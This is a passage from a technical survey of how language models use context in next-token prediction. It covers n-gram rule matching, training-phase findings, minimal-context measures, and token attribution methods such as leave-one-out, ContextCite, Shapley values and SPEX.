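One suitable control would add 602 control rules to the eight suffixes. Each would imitate a real rule with gaps and have about as many matches, but its kept tokens would come from an unrelated place in the stories. The experimenter would choose the closest rule as before. If the control rules raised agreement on TinyStories from 65.6% to 70%, for instance, only the remaining 8 points of the real rules' gain would be evidence that the right tokens matter.

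Researchers who study models' internal vectors already use controls like this. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) train simple classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as a word's part of speech from those vectors. Because a probe can score well just by memorising a label for each word, they train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract its score from the first probe's.

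A stricter test would choose the rule from the context alone, before looking at the model's prediction. Back-off already does this, so its 56.7% agreement is free of the problem. For rules that skip tokens, an experimenter could learn a selection method on one set of stories and measure agreement on another. If agreement came close to 78%, that would be strong evidence that the rules capture something systematic.

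Choosing rules on one training run and testing them on another would be easier but less conclusive. It would expose rules that happened to fit one run's noise, but if every run predicts "to" after "Roxy loved", a rule that predicts "to" by accident would pass on all of them.

Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. A rule describes a prediction if it fits after the fact, but to explain the prediction we would also need to know in advance which rule will fit and why. Even if we chose the rule in advance, a match would not show that the model ignores the tokens the rule leaves out, because the rule's counts come from the training data. To test that, we would have to change those tokens and run the model again.

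*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) obtains rules such as "Vancouver … speaks, then English" from the queries and keys of attention heads. It uses a fixed list of rules to predict when a given internal feature is active, rather than choosing a new rule for every prediction. It measures how many of the rules' positive predictions are correct and how many active cases they find. A rule that applies in the wrong place counts against the description, whereas Nguyen's method would not choose that rule. The paper's rules describe features inside the model, however, not the final prediction.

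### From shorter to longer patterns during training

Nguyen compared the model's predictions with those of the rules throughout training. At first, the model's predictions got closer to those of all the rules. Later, they moved away from those of rules that used four tokens or fewer, but kept getting closer to those of rules that used six or seven. The pattern was similar whether or not the rules skipped tokens.

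Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in a much wider range of models. They examined over 1,400 training checkpoints from transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and from small Mamba and RWKV models. For over 110,000 English words in context, they compared the probability each model gave the word with its n-gram probability. During training, the match with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the match with two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. Mamba and RWKV don't use standard attention but went through the same phases, so the phases can't depend on attention heads in particular.

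Michaelov and colleagues also tested how well a simple formula could account for the log-probabilities that the models assign to words. The formula adds three quantities with constant weights: the logarithm of the word's frequency, the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, and the similarity between its word vector and the average vector of the context. Early in training, it accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then declined but never fell below 50%, even for the largest models. The fit was almost the same on words not used to set the weights.

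The objection to Nguyen's method mostly doesn't apply to this result, since the weights are the same for every word. However, its n-grams are unbroken runs of words. The similarity measure does use separated words, and it remained useful after the researchers accounted for frequency and 5-gram probability. But it averages over the whole context, including the nearest words, so it can't show which words mattered.

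More recently, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in specific contexts while training models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on each token tended to stay level, fall sharply, and then level off again. They define a token's dependency length as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's full predictive performance. On average, the models learned tokens with longer dependency lengths later, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also reports that models learn long-range structure only gradually, in texts where useful context can extend to about 10,000 characters.

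Varre and colleagues' account of why training pauses at shorter patterns suggests one cause of this order. Another is that distant relationships are weaker, so a model needs more text to detect them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turn this second idea into a quantitative prediction. For every pair of tokens μ and ν, they measure how much more or less often ν occurs n places after μ than it would by chance:

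C(n) = p(μ, then ν after n places) − p(μ) · p(ν).

For n greater than 1, this statistic has a gap, because it marginalises over all the tokens in between. The strongest of these correlations falls with distance roughly as n^−β, while random error in the estimates falls as P^(−1/2), where P is the amount of text. A correlation at distance n is therefore detectable only when P is at least on the order of n^(2β). On TinyStories, β is about 0.88, so detecting a correlation at twice the distance takes about 2^1.76, or 3.4, times as much text.

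Cagnetta and colleagues combine β with γ, which describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. They estimate γ using trained models. Their theory predicts that the loss above its minimum falls as P^(−γ/2β). Ten times as much text should cut that excess by about 35% on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The losses of the transformers they trained closely followed both predictions.

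This is better evidence that statistics that skip tokens influence what a model learns, because no one chose a rule after seeing the model's answer. The theory still explains little about individual predictions. It assumes that once a model can detect relationships at distance n, it quickly learns to use all the tokens within that distance. The result is therefore about how much context a model can use, and the experiments tested it only up to a few tens of tokens. A correlation across a gap may also arise because each token influences the next, with no direct link between the two ends.

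### Older patterns remain

A model keeps its short patterns even when its predictions move away from them. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained transformers for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. They learned only which parameters to set to zero and left the rest at their trained values. In a model with 1 billion parameters, keeping only 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters reproduced bigram predictions with a correlation of 0.96. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with bigram predictions.

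These subnetworks matched bigram predictions most closely more than 2,000 training steps after the full model did, and they persisted to the end of training. Searching a model for parameters that fit a target is open to the same objection as searching for a rule. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high correlations even in untrained models, particularly after giving them a trained model's token vectors. The stronger evidence is that removing the bigram subnetworks from trained models severely damaged the models' predictions.

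Nguyen's overfitting test shows that a model can get worse at using short contexts. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, until its loss was rising on unseen stories but still falling on the training stories. When Nguyen gave the model only the last two to seven tokens of each context, the loss eventually rose on both sets of stories.

Nguyen suggests that the model was using its capacity to memorise complete contexts, which left less for learning the statistics of their parts. Researchers can therefore detect overfitting without setting any data aside, by testing the model on short pieces of its training text. They can stop training when the loss on these pieces starts to rise.

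### Transformers are poor at learning arbitrary tables

If transformers' predictions often resemble ratios of counts, they might be good at learning n-gram tables. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, using artificial sequences with known probabilities. They generated the sequences from n-gram models, some of which gave every context its own arbitrary next-symbol distribution, while others computed the distributions from shared vectors for the symbols, so that similar contexts had similar continuations.

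The table shows how far the learned distributions were from the true ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better). "Counting" is the best of several classical n-gram methods.

| True model | n | Number of symbols | Counting | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arbitrary | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| arbitrary | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| shared vectors | 6 | 8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| shared vectors | 8 | 64 | 25.7 | 9.5 |
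| shared vectors | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 |

Counting did far better than transformers on the arbitrary models, even though theory shows that a transformer can represent any n-gram model. With shared vectors, transformers did better than counting once the contexts were long and there were many symbols, which is closer to natural language. A simpler neural network that reads a fixed number of preceding symbols did better still, with a divergence of 11.2 in the last case. Using attention to select symbols didn't help there, because the true model used every position in a fixed-length context.

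Transformers therefore seem to learn n-gram statistics best when they can apply what they learn about one context to similar ones. Nguyen's rules can't fully capture this, because marginalising a position treats all tokens there alike. Nguyen suggests that large models may instead apply rules to categories of words, but leaves formulating such rules to future work.

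## How much of the context does a prediction need?

Nguyen's rules use at most seven context tokens and can still match most of a model's top predictions, which suggests that many predictions need little context. We can test this more directly by removing or scrambling part of the context and running the model again.

### The shortest suffix that works

*Short-Context Dominance* defines minimal context length as the length of the shortest suffix from which a model predicts the true next token with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. If the true next token is "are", a suffix that gives "are" 55% and "is" 30% is long enough, but one that gives them 45% and 35% is too short because the margin is only 0.1.

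The researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B on six collections of text. For Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia, they used the first 1,000 tokens of each document. For US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, they used documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They sampled 100 positions from each of 100 documents per collection, and kept only predictions that were correct and confident with the full context. They tested suffixes of the context starting at 32 tokens, adding 16 tokens at a time in the short documents and 64 in the long ones. To keep every token in its original position, they left the whole text in place and blocked attention to the tokens before the suffix.

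In documents of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for smaller margins, for seven other languages, and for mathematics, medical abstracts and computer code.

This result applies mostly to predictable tokens, because the filter keeps only correct and confident predictions, which the model seldom makes where several words could plausibly come next. Passing the test also shows only that the suffix is enough to make the prediction. If a name occurs both 20 and 2,000 tokens back, the short suffix passes, but the model may use both occurrences when it has the full context.

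The minimal lengths of the remaining predictions varied widely. In the long documents, the number of predictions with minimal length ℓ fell roughly as ℓ^−1.5 to ℓ^−2. This decline is slow enough that the rare predictions needing thousands of tokens raise the average minimal length well above the typical one.

### Matching the whole distribution

A suffix can preserve the top token while changing the probabilities of the others. The researchers therefore defined a second measure, the shortest suffix whose next-token distribution is close to the one from the full context. It doesn't require knowing the true next token. They measured closeness by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which for distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2 is

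JSD(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the full context gives "are" 60% and "were" 40%, and a suffix gives them 80% and 20%. The distance is about 0.16, so the suffix passes at a threshold of 0.2 but fails at 0.1. If "are" is the true token, the suffix passes the first test easily.

The table shows how often a short suffix was enough for LLaMA-3 under each measure.

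| Text | Longest suffix allowed | Predicts the true token | Matches the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

Under the second measure, most predictions in all three collections needed a longer suffix. Distant text evidently changes the probabilities much more often than it changes which token is most likely.

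With a threshold of 0.2, short suffixes were still the most common result. At 0.1, the results spread more evenly over all lengths, and in some cases they formed a U shape, with many predictions needing either very little of the context or nearly all of it. This is partly because a stricter threshold moves more predictions towards the full context, which always passes because its distance from itself is zero. Predictions that are almost certain from nearby text, such as the second half of a split word, probably still need only a short suffix.

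The U shape came mainly from contexts of 200 tokens or fewer. The researchers varied the suffix length in tenths of the context, and a tenth is 20 tokens in a context of 200 but 650 tokens in a context of 6,500. Removing most of a short context takes away nearby words that matter for grammar. In long documents, few predictions needed the full text.

The effect of the threshold also depends on how many candidate tokens the comparison includes. If the comparison keeps only the most probable token, the two distributions either match exactly or differ completely, so a stricter threshold changes nothing. Nucleus sampling, a common way of generating text, keeps the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability, here 90%, so more probabilities have to match and the results flatten.

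### Boosting tokens that depend on distant text

If most training examples need only nearby text, models may learn to rely on it too much. *Short-Context Dominance* tests this with a method called TaBoo, which compares the prediction from the full context with the prediction from the last 32 tokens. When the two distributions are more than about 0.12 apart, TaBoo selects every token whose probability is at least 0.05 higher with the full context. It multiplies their probabilities by a constant, rescales the distribution to sum to 1, and samples the next token.

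The researchers tested TaBoo with four models on three sets of questions about long texts. One model couldn't fit the texts of one set, which left 11 combinations of model and question set. TaBoo raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 1.2 to 9.6 points in all 11. It also beat an earlier method that adjusts every prediction in ten of the 11 combinations.

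The gains suggest that ordinary sampling gives too little weight to answers supported by distant text. However, boosting the most likely answers also makes sampling less random, which could raise the average score by itself. The researchers generated five answers to each question and also scored the best of the five. By that score, ordinary sampling was slightly better than TaBoo in four of the 11 combinations. In those cases, the models could already produce good answers, and TaBoo made them do so more consistently.

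### What a suffix can't show

Both measures of context length work only by shortening a suffix, so neither can detect whether a model skips tokens within it. In the first experiment, the shortest suffix was 32 tokens, long enough to hold "The keys to the old cabinet are" several times. A window of 32 tokens has about 4.3 billion subsets, and only 33 of them are suffixes, counting the empty one. A model could use three separated tokens in that window or all 32, and the result would be the same.

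A long minimal suffix is also ambiguous, because the prediction may need only a few of its tokens. To check that they could detect dependence on distant text, the researchers inserted a sentence giving a random six-digit "magic number" into a document and asked for the number at the end. The answer needs only the number and the question, but if the number comes early, the minimal suffix can be thousands of tokens long. So although short suffixes are often enough, predictions could still rely heavily on non-contiguous tokens, both within those suffixes and in the minority of cases that need long ones.

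### Most predictions and the average prediction

The average prediction keeps improving with much longer contexts. Scheibner measured how many bits per character four models needed to encode web text, and the average was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. For poetry, it seemed to level off.

A growing share of almost certain tokens and a slow decline in uncertainty about the rest contributed about equally to the falling uncertainty on web text. The first change could come from a minority of predictions, such as names already established in the text. The second suggests that distant text slightly changes many predictions, which can affect the whole-distribution measure but has little effect on the top-token measure.

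In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted how many individual predictions improve with longer context. Using six books, they repeatedly doubled the context of three models, from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each doubling made 40 to 55% of the true next tokens more probable and 35 to 46% less probable. The count includes tiny changes, so it doesn't show that half of all tokens need distant text. Over the whole range, the average loss of one model, Yi, fell only from 2.105 to 2.015.

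Nouns and adjectives gained most from the longer context, as did the first token of a word that the tokenizer had split. Tokens also tended to gain more when the added text contained more copies of the five-token phrase they completed, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. We would expect this if induction heads find earlier copies of a phrase. But Hu and colleagues warn that longer contexts made the models more confident even when they were wrong, so some of the improvement on correct tokens may come from a general increase in confidence.

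### Keeping only some of the distant words

Deleting some words throughout the distant text tests selective use more directly than cutting the text short. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) did this and trained a new model for each way of altering the text. They wanted to measure usable information, the information a given kind of model can extract.

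Their example is a text that first gives a hashed (scrambled) version of a user's password and later introduces the password itself. In principle, the hash almost determines the password, because very few passwords produce it. But no efficient method can work backwards from the hash, so for a language model it contains no usable information. To measure the usable information in a piece of context, we train one model with it and another without it, then compare their losses on unseen text. The share that an alteration removes is

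(loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text).

Suppose the loss is 3.10 without the distant text, 3.00 with it and 3.02 with only its nouns. Deleting the other words then removes 20% of the usable information, because it gives up 0.02 of the 0.10 reduction in loss.

O'Connor and Andreas trained models with GPT-2's architecture on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. They altered a block of 512 tokens and left the text after it intact. The mid-range results cover predictions of the first 256 tokens after the altered block, and the long-range results cover predictions of the next 256.

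| Change to the distant text | Information removed, mid-range | Information removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| replace it with earlier text from the same source | 55% | 69% |
| keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| keep only nouns | 20% | none (predictions improved) |

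According to the paper's abstract, shuffling words within sentences or deleting everything except nouns removes less than 15% of the usable information at both ranges. In the detailed results, however, deleting everything except nouns removed 20% at mid-range, and fully shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55% at long range. Keeping both nouns and verbs reduced the mid-range loss to 13%.

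The noun result is evidence for selective use because the nouns form a non-contiguous subset of the context. Keeping only the nouns turns "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board" into "Pierre Vinken years board", and text reduced this way still provides most of the benefit of the full distant context. The nouns do more than indicate the topic, since earlier text from the same source, which usually has a similar topic, is a poor substitute. But only the distant text was reduced to nouns, while the nearest words and their grammar stayed intact.

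Training a new model for each alteration shows which words are enough for a model adapted to them, but not which words an ordinary model uses. When O'Connor and Andreas altered the text only at test time, deleting words harmed predictions much more. The long-range improvement from keeping only nouns is probably not a general property of language. The models fitted their training text noticeably better than unseen text, and O'Connor and Andreas suggest that removing words reduced this overfitting. The long-range percentages are also shares of a small total, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only about 4%.

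### Similar tests on larger models

Recent studies alter the input to trained models, since retraining a large model for every alteration would be expensive. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,024 tokens of context, either intact or shuffled, before a 30-token passage. The extra benefit of intact order per added token fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance in ten collections of writing and speech. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern.

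If the benefit of each token is exactly proportional to 1/distance, the tokens 100 to 1,000 places back contribute as much in total as those 10 to 100 places back, because there are ten times as many of them. Here the benefit is measured in perplexity. When Barenholtz measured log-probabilities instead, the benefit fell as distance^−1.18, so the more distant group contributed about two-thirds as much as the nearer one.

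Further tests separated the effect of sentence order from that of sentence content. Sentence order mattered mostly within about 100 tokens. At longer distances, nearly all the benefit came from keeping the words of each sentence together. This agrees with the 2021 results, in which shuffling sentences removed little long-range information but shuffling all words removed most of it. The agreement matters because the two methods have different weaknesses. A finished model's training included little shuffled text, so part of its loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

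Barenholtz also deleted earlier sentences one at a time. Deleting a sentence made the prediction worse in about 90% of cases at short range and in 55 to 60% of cases beyond 500 tokens. Barenholtz concludes that influence is spread broadly over the earlier text. But random effects alone would make predictions worse about half the time, so 55 to 60% is weak evidence that most distant sentences matter. The target passage also contains 30 tokens, and each could depend on a different sentence. The passage as a whole can therefore depend on many sentences even if each prediction depends on only a few earlier words.

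Deleting function words from the input of already trained models gave a different result from the noun experiment. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed common words such as "the" and "and" from test questions. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 36.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, and from 38.8% to 33.1% on BABILong, which hides facts in long texts. Removing only articles lowered the MMLU score to 41.5% but left the BABILong score unchanged. Even when they removed only words and punctuation marks that GPT-4o judged unnecessary to the meaning, accuracy fell to 40.3% on MMLU and 36.0% on BABILong.

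This is compatible with the noun result, because the models had no training on thinned text and the deletions also affected the questions. But it shows that a word can matter for reasons other than its meaning. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal vectors at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from articles, other determiners and punctuation, and worst from nouns. Deleting "the" may therefore remove information about earlier words that the model gathers at that position.

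### Letting each head choose its tokens

Another approach leaves the text intact and limits how many tokens each attention head can use. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) kept only the N tokens with the highest attention weights at every head, layer and position, and set the other weights to zero. These tokens can lie anywhere in the context, so the set can have gaps, unlike a suffix. In nine models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, fairly small sets kept the loss close to normal, while random sets of the same size raised it much more.

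The required N grew as the context increased from 256 to 2,048 tokens, though more slowly than the context itself. Longer contexts may contain more useful tokens, but they also contain more competitors for attention. If K tokens are useful and each of the other L − K has a probability p of scoring higher than the weakest useful one, a head must keep on average

K + (L − K)p

tokens to include all the useful ones. With K = 3, L = 1,000 and p = 2%, that is about 23 tokens. With L = 4,000 it is about 43, even if p falls to 1%. In a test with a single relevant fact, adding up to 4,000 tokens of background did increase the required N substantially in several models.

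Part of the required N is due to how tokens are removed. Setting their weights to zero discards their information but also shrinks the head's output. If every token had the same value vector, one token with its weight rescaled to 1 would reproduce the output exactly, but without rescaling, the head would need nearly all the tokens. When Mudarisov and colleagues rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, the required N often fell substantially.

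They also point out that N doesn't identify one subset of the context that the model uses, because the tokens kept can differ from head to head. In a model with 1,024 heads, keeping 16 tokens per head allows up to 16,384 selections at the last position alone. Together, these could cover a 1,000-token context many times over, even though each head uses only 16 tokens.

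## Which tokens did a given prediction use, and did they act jointly?

We can know how much context a prediction needs without knowing which tokens it used. To find out, we can treat the model as a black box by removing some tokens, running it again and seeing how the output changes. But there are too many combinations of tokens to try them all. A context of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹ subsets. Even deleting each of its 166 million triples once would take 19 days for a single prediction at 100 runs per second.

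Practical methods therefore test a tiny fraction of the subsets and make assumptions about the rest. Two simple cases show what each method can miss. Suppose only two tokens, a and b, affect a prediction, and the score f is 1 if the model makes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the first case, the model makes the prediction only if both tokens are present. In the second, either token is enough, as "these" or "keys" alone might be enough for the model to predict a plural verb.

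### Deleting one token at a time

The simplest method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, deletes each token in turn and records how far the prediction's score falls. For 1,000 tokens, this takes 1,001 runs, including one with the full text. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by running the deletions on a smaller model, but reports that smaller models give less faithful scores.

If the prediction needs both a and b, deleting either one destroys it, so leave-one-out gives each token a score of 1. If either token is enough, deleting one changes nothing because the other remains, so both get 0, even though deleting both would destroy the prediction. This problem is common in long texts, which repeat names and topics. Deleting pairs doesn't fully solve it, because if three tokens are each enough, deleting any two of them changes nothing.

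Deletion can also change the output by making the text unnatural. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that unnatural text may trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. The output may also stay the same after a deletion because the model learned the answer in training. If we delete the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and the model still answers "Paris", we can't conclude that it didn't use the sentence when it was there.

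### Building up a sufficient subset

Vafa and colleagues start with no tokens and add them one at a time, rather than deleting tokens from the full context. At each step, their greedy search tries every remaining token and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the model's original prediction. It stops when that prediction becomes the most probable one. Finding seven tokens in a context of 1,000 takes 6,979 runs of the model, but most of them take little compute because their inputs contain at most seven tokens.

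The greedy search was tested on a version of GPT-2 further trained on incomplete contexts. In one prompt, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a dream in a long parenthesis, and ends with "I was staying in the capital,". The model predicts "Tokyo" with or without the parenthesis. Over many prompts of this kind, greedy search found sufficient subsets averaging 7.1 tokens. Adding tokens in order of their attention weights or gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token's vector) required 14.5 to 38 tokens. On 40 examples where exhaustive search was feasible, the greedy subsets were about 1.2 times the minimum size.

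Nearly all the subsets from every method contained the essential word, such as "Japan", but 57% of the greedy subsets also contained at least one token from the irrelevant parenthesis. Greedy search never removes a token, so one that helped at an early step stays even if later additions make it unnecessary.

The search also returns only one subset, even if several are sufficient. If either a or b is enough, it stops after finding one and misses the other. If the prediction needs both, neither may increase the probability on its own. This happens in the four-string counterexample, where the first two letters together determine the fourth but neither helps predict it alone. In a long text, the search could add several irrelevant tokens before choosing one of the two that matter.

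Vafa and colleagues also compared the subsets with human judgements on 107 story passages. One person ranked the words by how much they helped to predict the final word, and a second person saw the ranked words one at a time until they guessed the final word. Greedy subsets averaged 17.9 tokens and overlapped more with the human selections than other methods' subsets did, but the overlap was only 25% (shared words divided by all words in either selection). This comparison tests whether an explanation seems sensible to people, who may use different words from the model.

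### Fitting a formula to random deletions

Another approach deletes many parts of the context at once. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) keep or delete each sentence at random and measure the probability that the model still produces its original response. After repeating this with different random selections, they fit a linear formula:

log-odds of the response ≈ w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_d m_d,

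where d is the number of sentences and mᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight wᵢ is the score for sentence i. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. If only a few sentences matter, it can find them in fewer runs than there are sentences.

In one example with a 98-sentence context, 32 random deletions were enough to show that two sentences accounted for most of a response about the weather in Antarctica. Deleting both lowered the response's log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so both mattered but hardly interacted on the log-odds scale.

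Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two models and three tasks: answering questions about one article, answering questions that draw on several documents, and summarising news. With 32 deletions, it consistently matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. They compared the methods by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and by predicting the effects of new random deletions. Both tests use the same kind of deletion as the fitting, so they can't reveal distortions caused by deletion itself.

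The method can score a single token of the response, but it mostly divides the context into sentences. We can't tell from a sentence's score whether the model used all the words in the sentence or only a few separated ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the method to individual context tokens instead.

Random deletion detects redundant tokens that leave-one-out misses, because some runs remove b and show the effect of a alone. If either token is enough, a makes a difference only when b is absent, and if both are needed, only when b is present. Since b is absent half the time, a's average effect is 1/2 in both cases. Fitting a linear formula directly to f, without a penalty, would give the same weights for both.

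### Shapley values and interactions

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's payoff among its members. To calculate them here, we start with every token hidden and reveal the tokens one at a time in a random order. A token's Shapley value is the change in the score when we reveal it, averaged over all possible orders. As a formula,

φᵢ = Σ_T [ f(T with i) − f(T) ] / ( n · C(n−1, |T|) ),

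where n is the number of tokens, T runs over all subsets that don't include i, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of subsets of that size. If the prediction needs both a and b, revealing a changes the score only when b is already visible. If either is enough, it changes the score only when b is still hidden. Each happens in half the orders, so both tokens get 1/2 in either case.

Replacing the divisor with 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives the Banzhaf value, which weights every subset equally. A linear fit to uniformly random deletions estimates this value. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal in both two-token cases but can differ widely when more tokens are redundant. If any one of ten tokens is enough for the prediction, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512, because a random selection rarely hides all nine others.

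To tell the two cases apart, we need the interaction, f(a, b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither). The table adds two more cases. In one, each token independently contributes half the score. The other is an idealised double negative, such as "never fails" in a positive film review. The review stays positive with both words or neither, but either word alone makes it negative.

| Case | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values | Interaction |
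|---|---|---|---|
| both tokens needed | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | +1 |
| either token enough | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
| each adds half | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| double negative | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +2 |

The Shapley values are the same in the first three cases. In the fourth, they are zero even though removing either word reverses the result. With two tokens, we could recover the interaction from the first two columns, since the leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value is always half the interaction. With more tokens, this difference combines a token's interactions with all the others and doesn't identify which of them the token acts with.

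*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) describes how these scores extend to larger groups. The interaction among three tokens is their joint effect minus their separate effects and the interactions of all three pairs. Its size can depend on which other tokens are present, so an interaction index averages it over subsets of the others. Calculating any of these indices exactly for n tokens takes 2ⁿ runs, which is feasible for ten tokens but not for 100.

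### Finding interactions without trying them all

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, estimate interactions in texts of about 1,000 words. Their method relies on two assumptions: only a small number of interactions matter, and each involves only a few words. It masks words by replacing them with a placeholder for unknown text and then fits a formula that includes products of words. For two words, the formula is

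f = c₀ + c_a s_a + c_b s_b + c_ab s_a s_b,

where s is +1 for a visible word and −1 for a masked one. If the prediction needs both words, all four coefficients are 1/4. If either is enough, c₀ is 3/4, c_a and c_b are still 1/4, and c_ab is −1/4. The single-word coefficients are therefore the same in both cases, and the pair's coefficient has the opposite sign. For the double negative, c₀ and c_ab are 1/2 and the single-word coefficients are zero.

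The formula, called a Fourier expansion, has one coefficient for every subset of the n words, including the empty one. It explains why Shapley values blur joint effects. Kang and colleagues derive that a word's Shapley value depends only on the coefficients of subsets with an odd number of words, so the coefficients of pairs don't affect it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this fact to estimate Shapley values from odd-sized subsets alone.

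SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps:

1. **Run the model on structured masks.** SPEX draws eight random masks and forms all 256 combinations of them. A short calculation on the 256 outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups and gives the total for each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient, which makes up most of the total.
2. **Identify the words.** SPEX runs the 256 masks again with a chosen selection of words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. A group's total changes sign if its large coefficient belongs to a subset containing an odd number of the switched words. Each repetition therefore answers one yes-or-no question about the subset. SPEX chooses the questions using an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication, so it can identify the subset even if noise makes some answers wrong.
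3. **Subtract and repeat.** After finding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the totals. This can leave another coefficient alone in its group, so SPEX can identify that one next.
4. **Calculate the scores.** The recovered coefficients form an approximate formula for f, from which Shapley values and interactions follow directly.

Switching the words one by one would require one repetition per word. With the code, a text of 467 to 973 words needs only 50 repetitions plus the original run. SPEX uses three different groupings in case two large coefficients fall into the same group, so the total is 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model calls.

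Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews ("Sentiment"), counting and arithmetic questions about a paragraph (DROP), and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). They measured faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the model's output under new random masks that a formula accounts for. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores words or sentences separately.

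| Dataset | Unit | Units per text | Model calls | Best separate scores, R² | SPEX, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | words | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | words | 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | words | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | words | 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | words | 512–1,023 | 39,168–43,008 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
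| HotpotQA | sentences | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

SPEX did better in every row, so interactions account for some of the models' behaviour that separate scores miss. Its perfect result for the shortest reviews is unsurprising, since a text of up to 14 words has at most 16,384 possible masks, and testing them all would take fewer calls than SPEX used. The result for reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words is more impressive, since an average of 82 coefficients accounted for 71% of the variation.

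The film-review test provides no direct evidence about next-token prediction, because its model was a classifier that reads text in both directions. The other two tests used a decoder-only Llama model with 3 billion parameters and measured the probability of its whole original answer. None of the tests used individual tokens as units.

Random masking also hides about half the words. In a 300-word text, almost every mask leaves between 120 and 180 words visible. A high R² therefore shows that the formula predicts the model's behaviour on half-erased text, and the model may combine words differently when none are hidden.

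### Do the interactions match known evidence?

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, which allow a partial check of SPEX's results. In one context of 128 sentences, the three labelled sentences formed the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found. On average, SPEX also recovered more of the labelled sentences than other interaction methods. The labels don't mark which sentences a model must combine, so they are stronger evidence that SPEX found the relevant sentences than that the model used them jointly.

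Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from five people. The correct answer to "You should not pull the lever" was then "True", but GPT-4o mini (2024) answered "False" 92.1% of the time. The score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which comes close to measuring a single next-token prediction.

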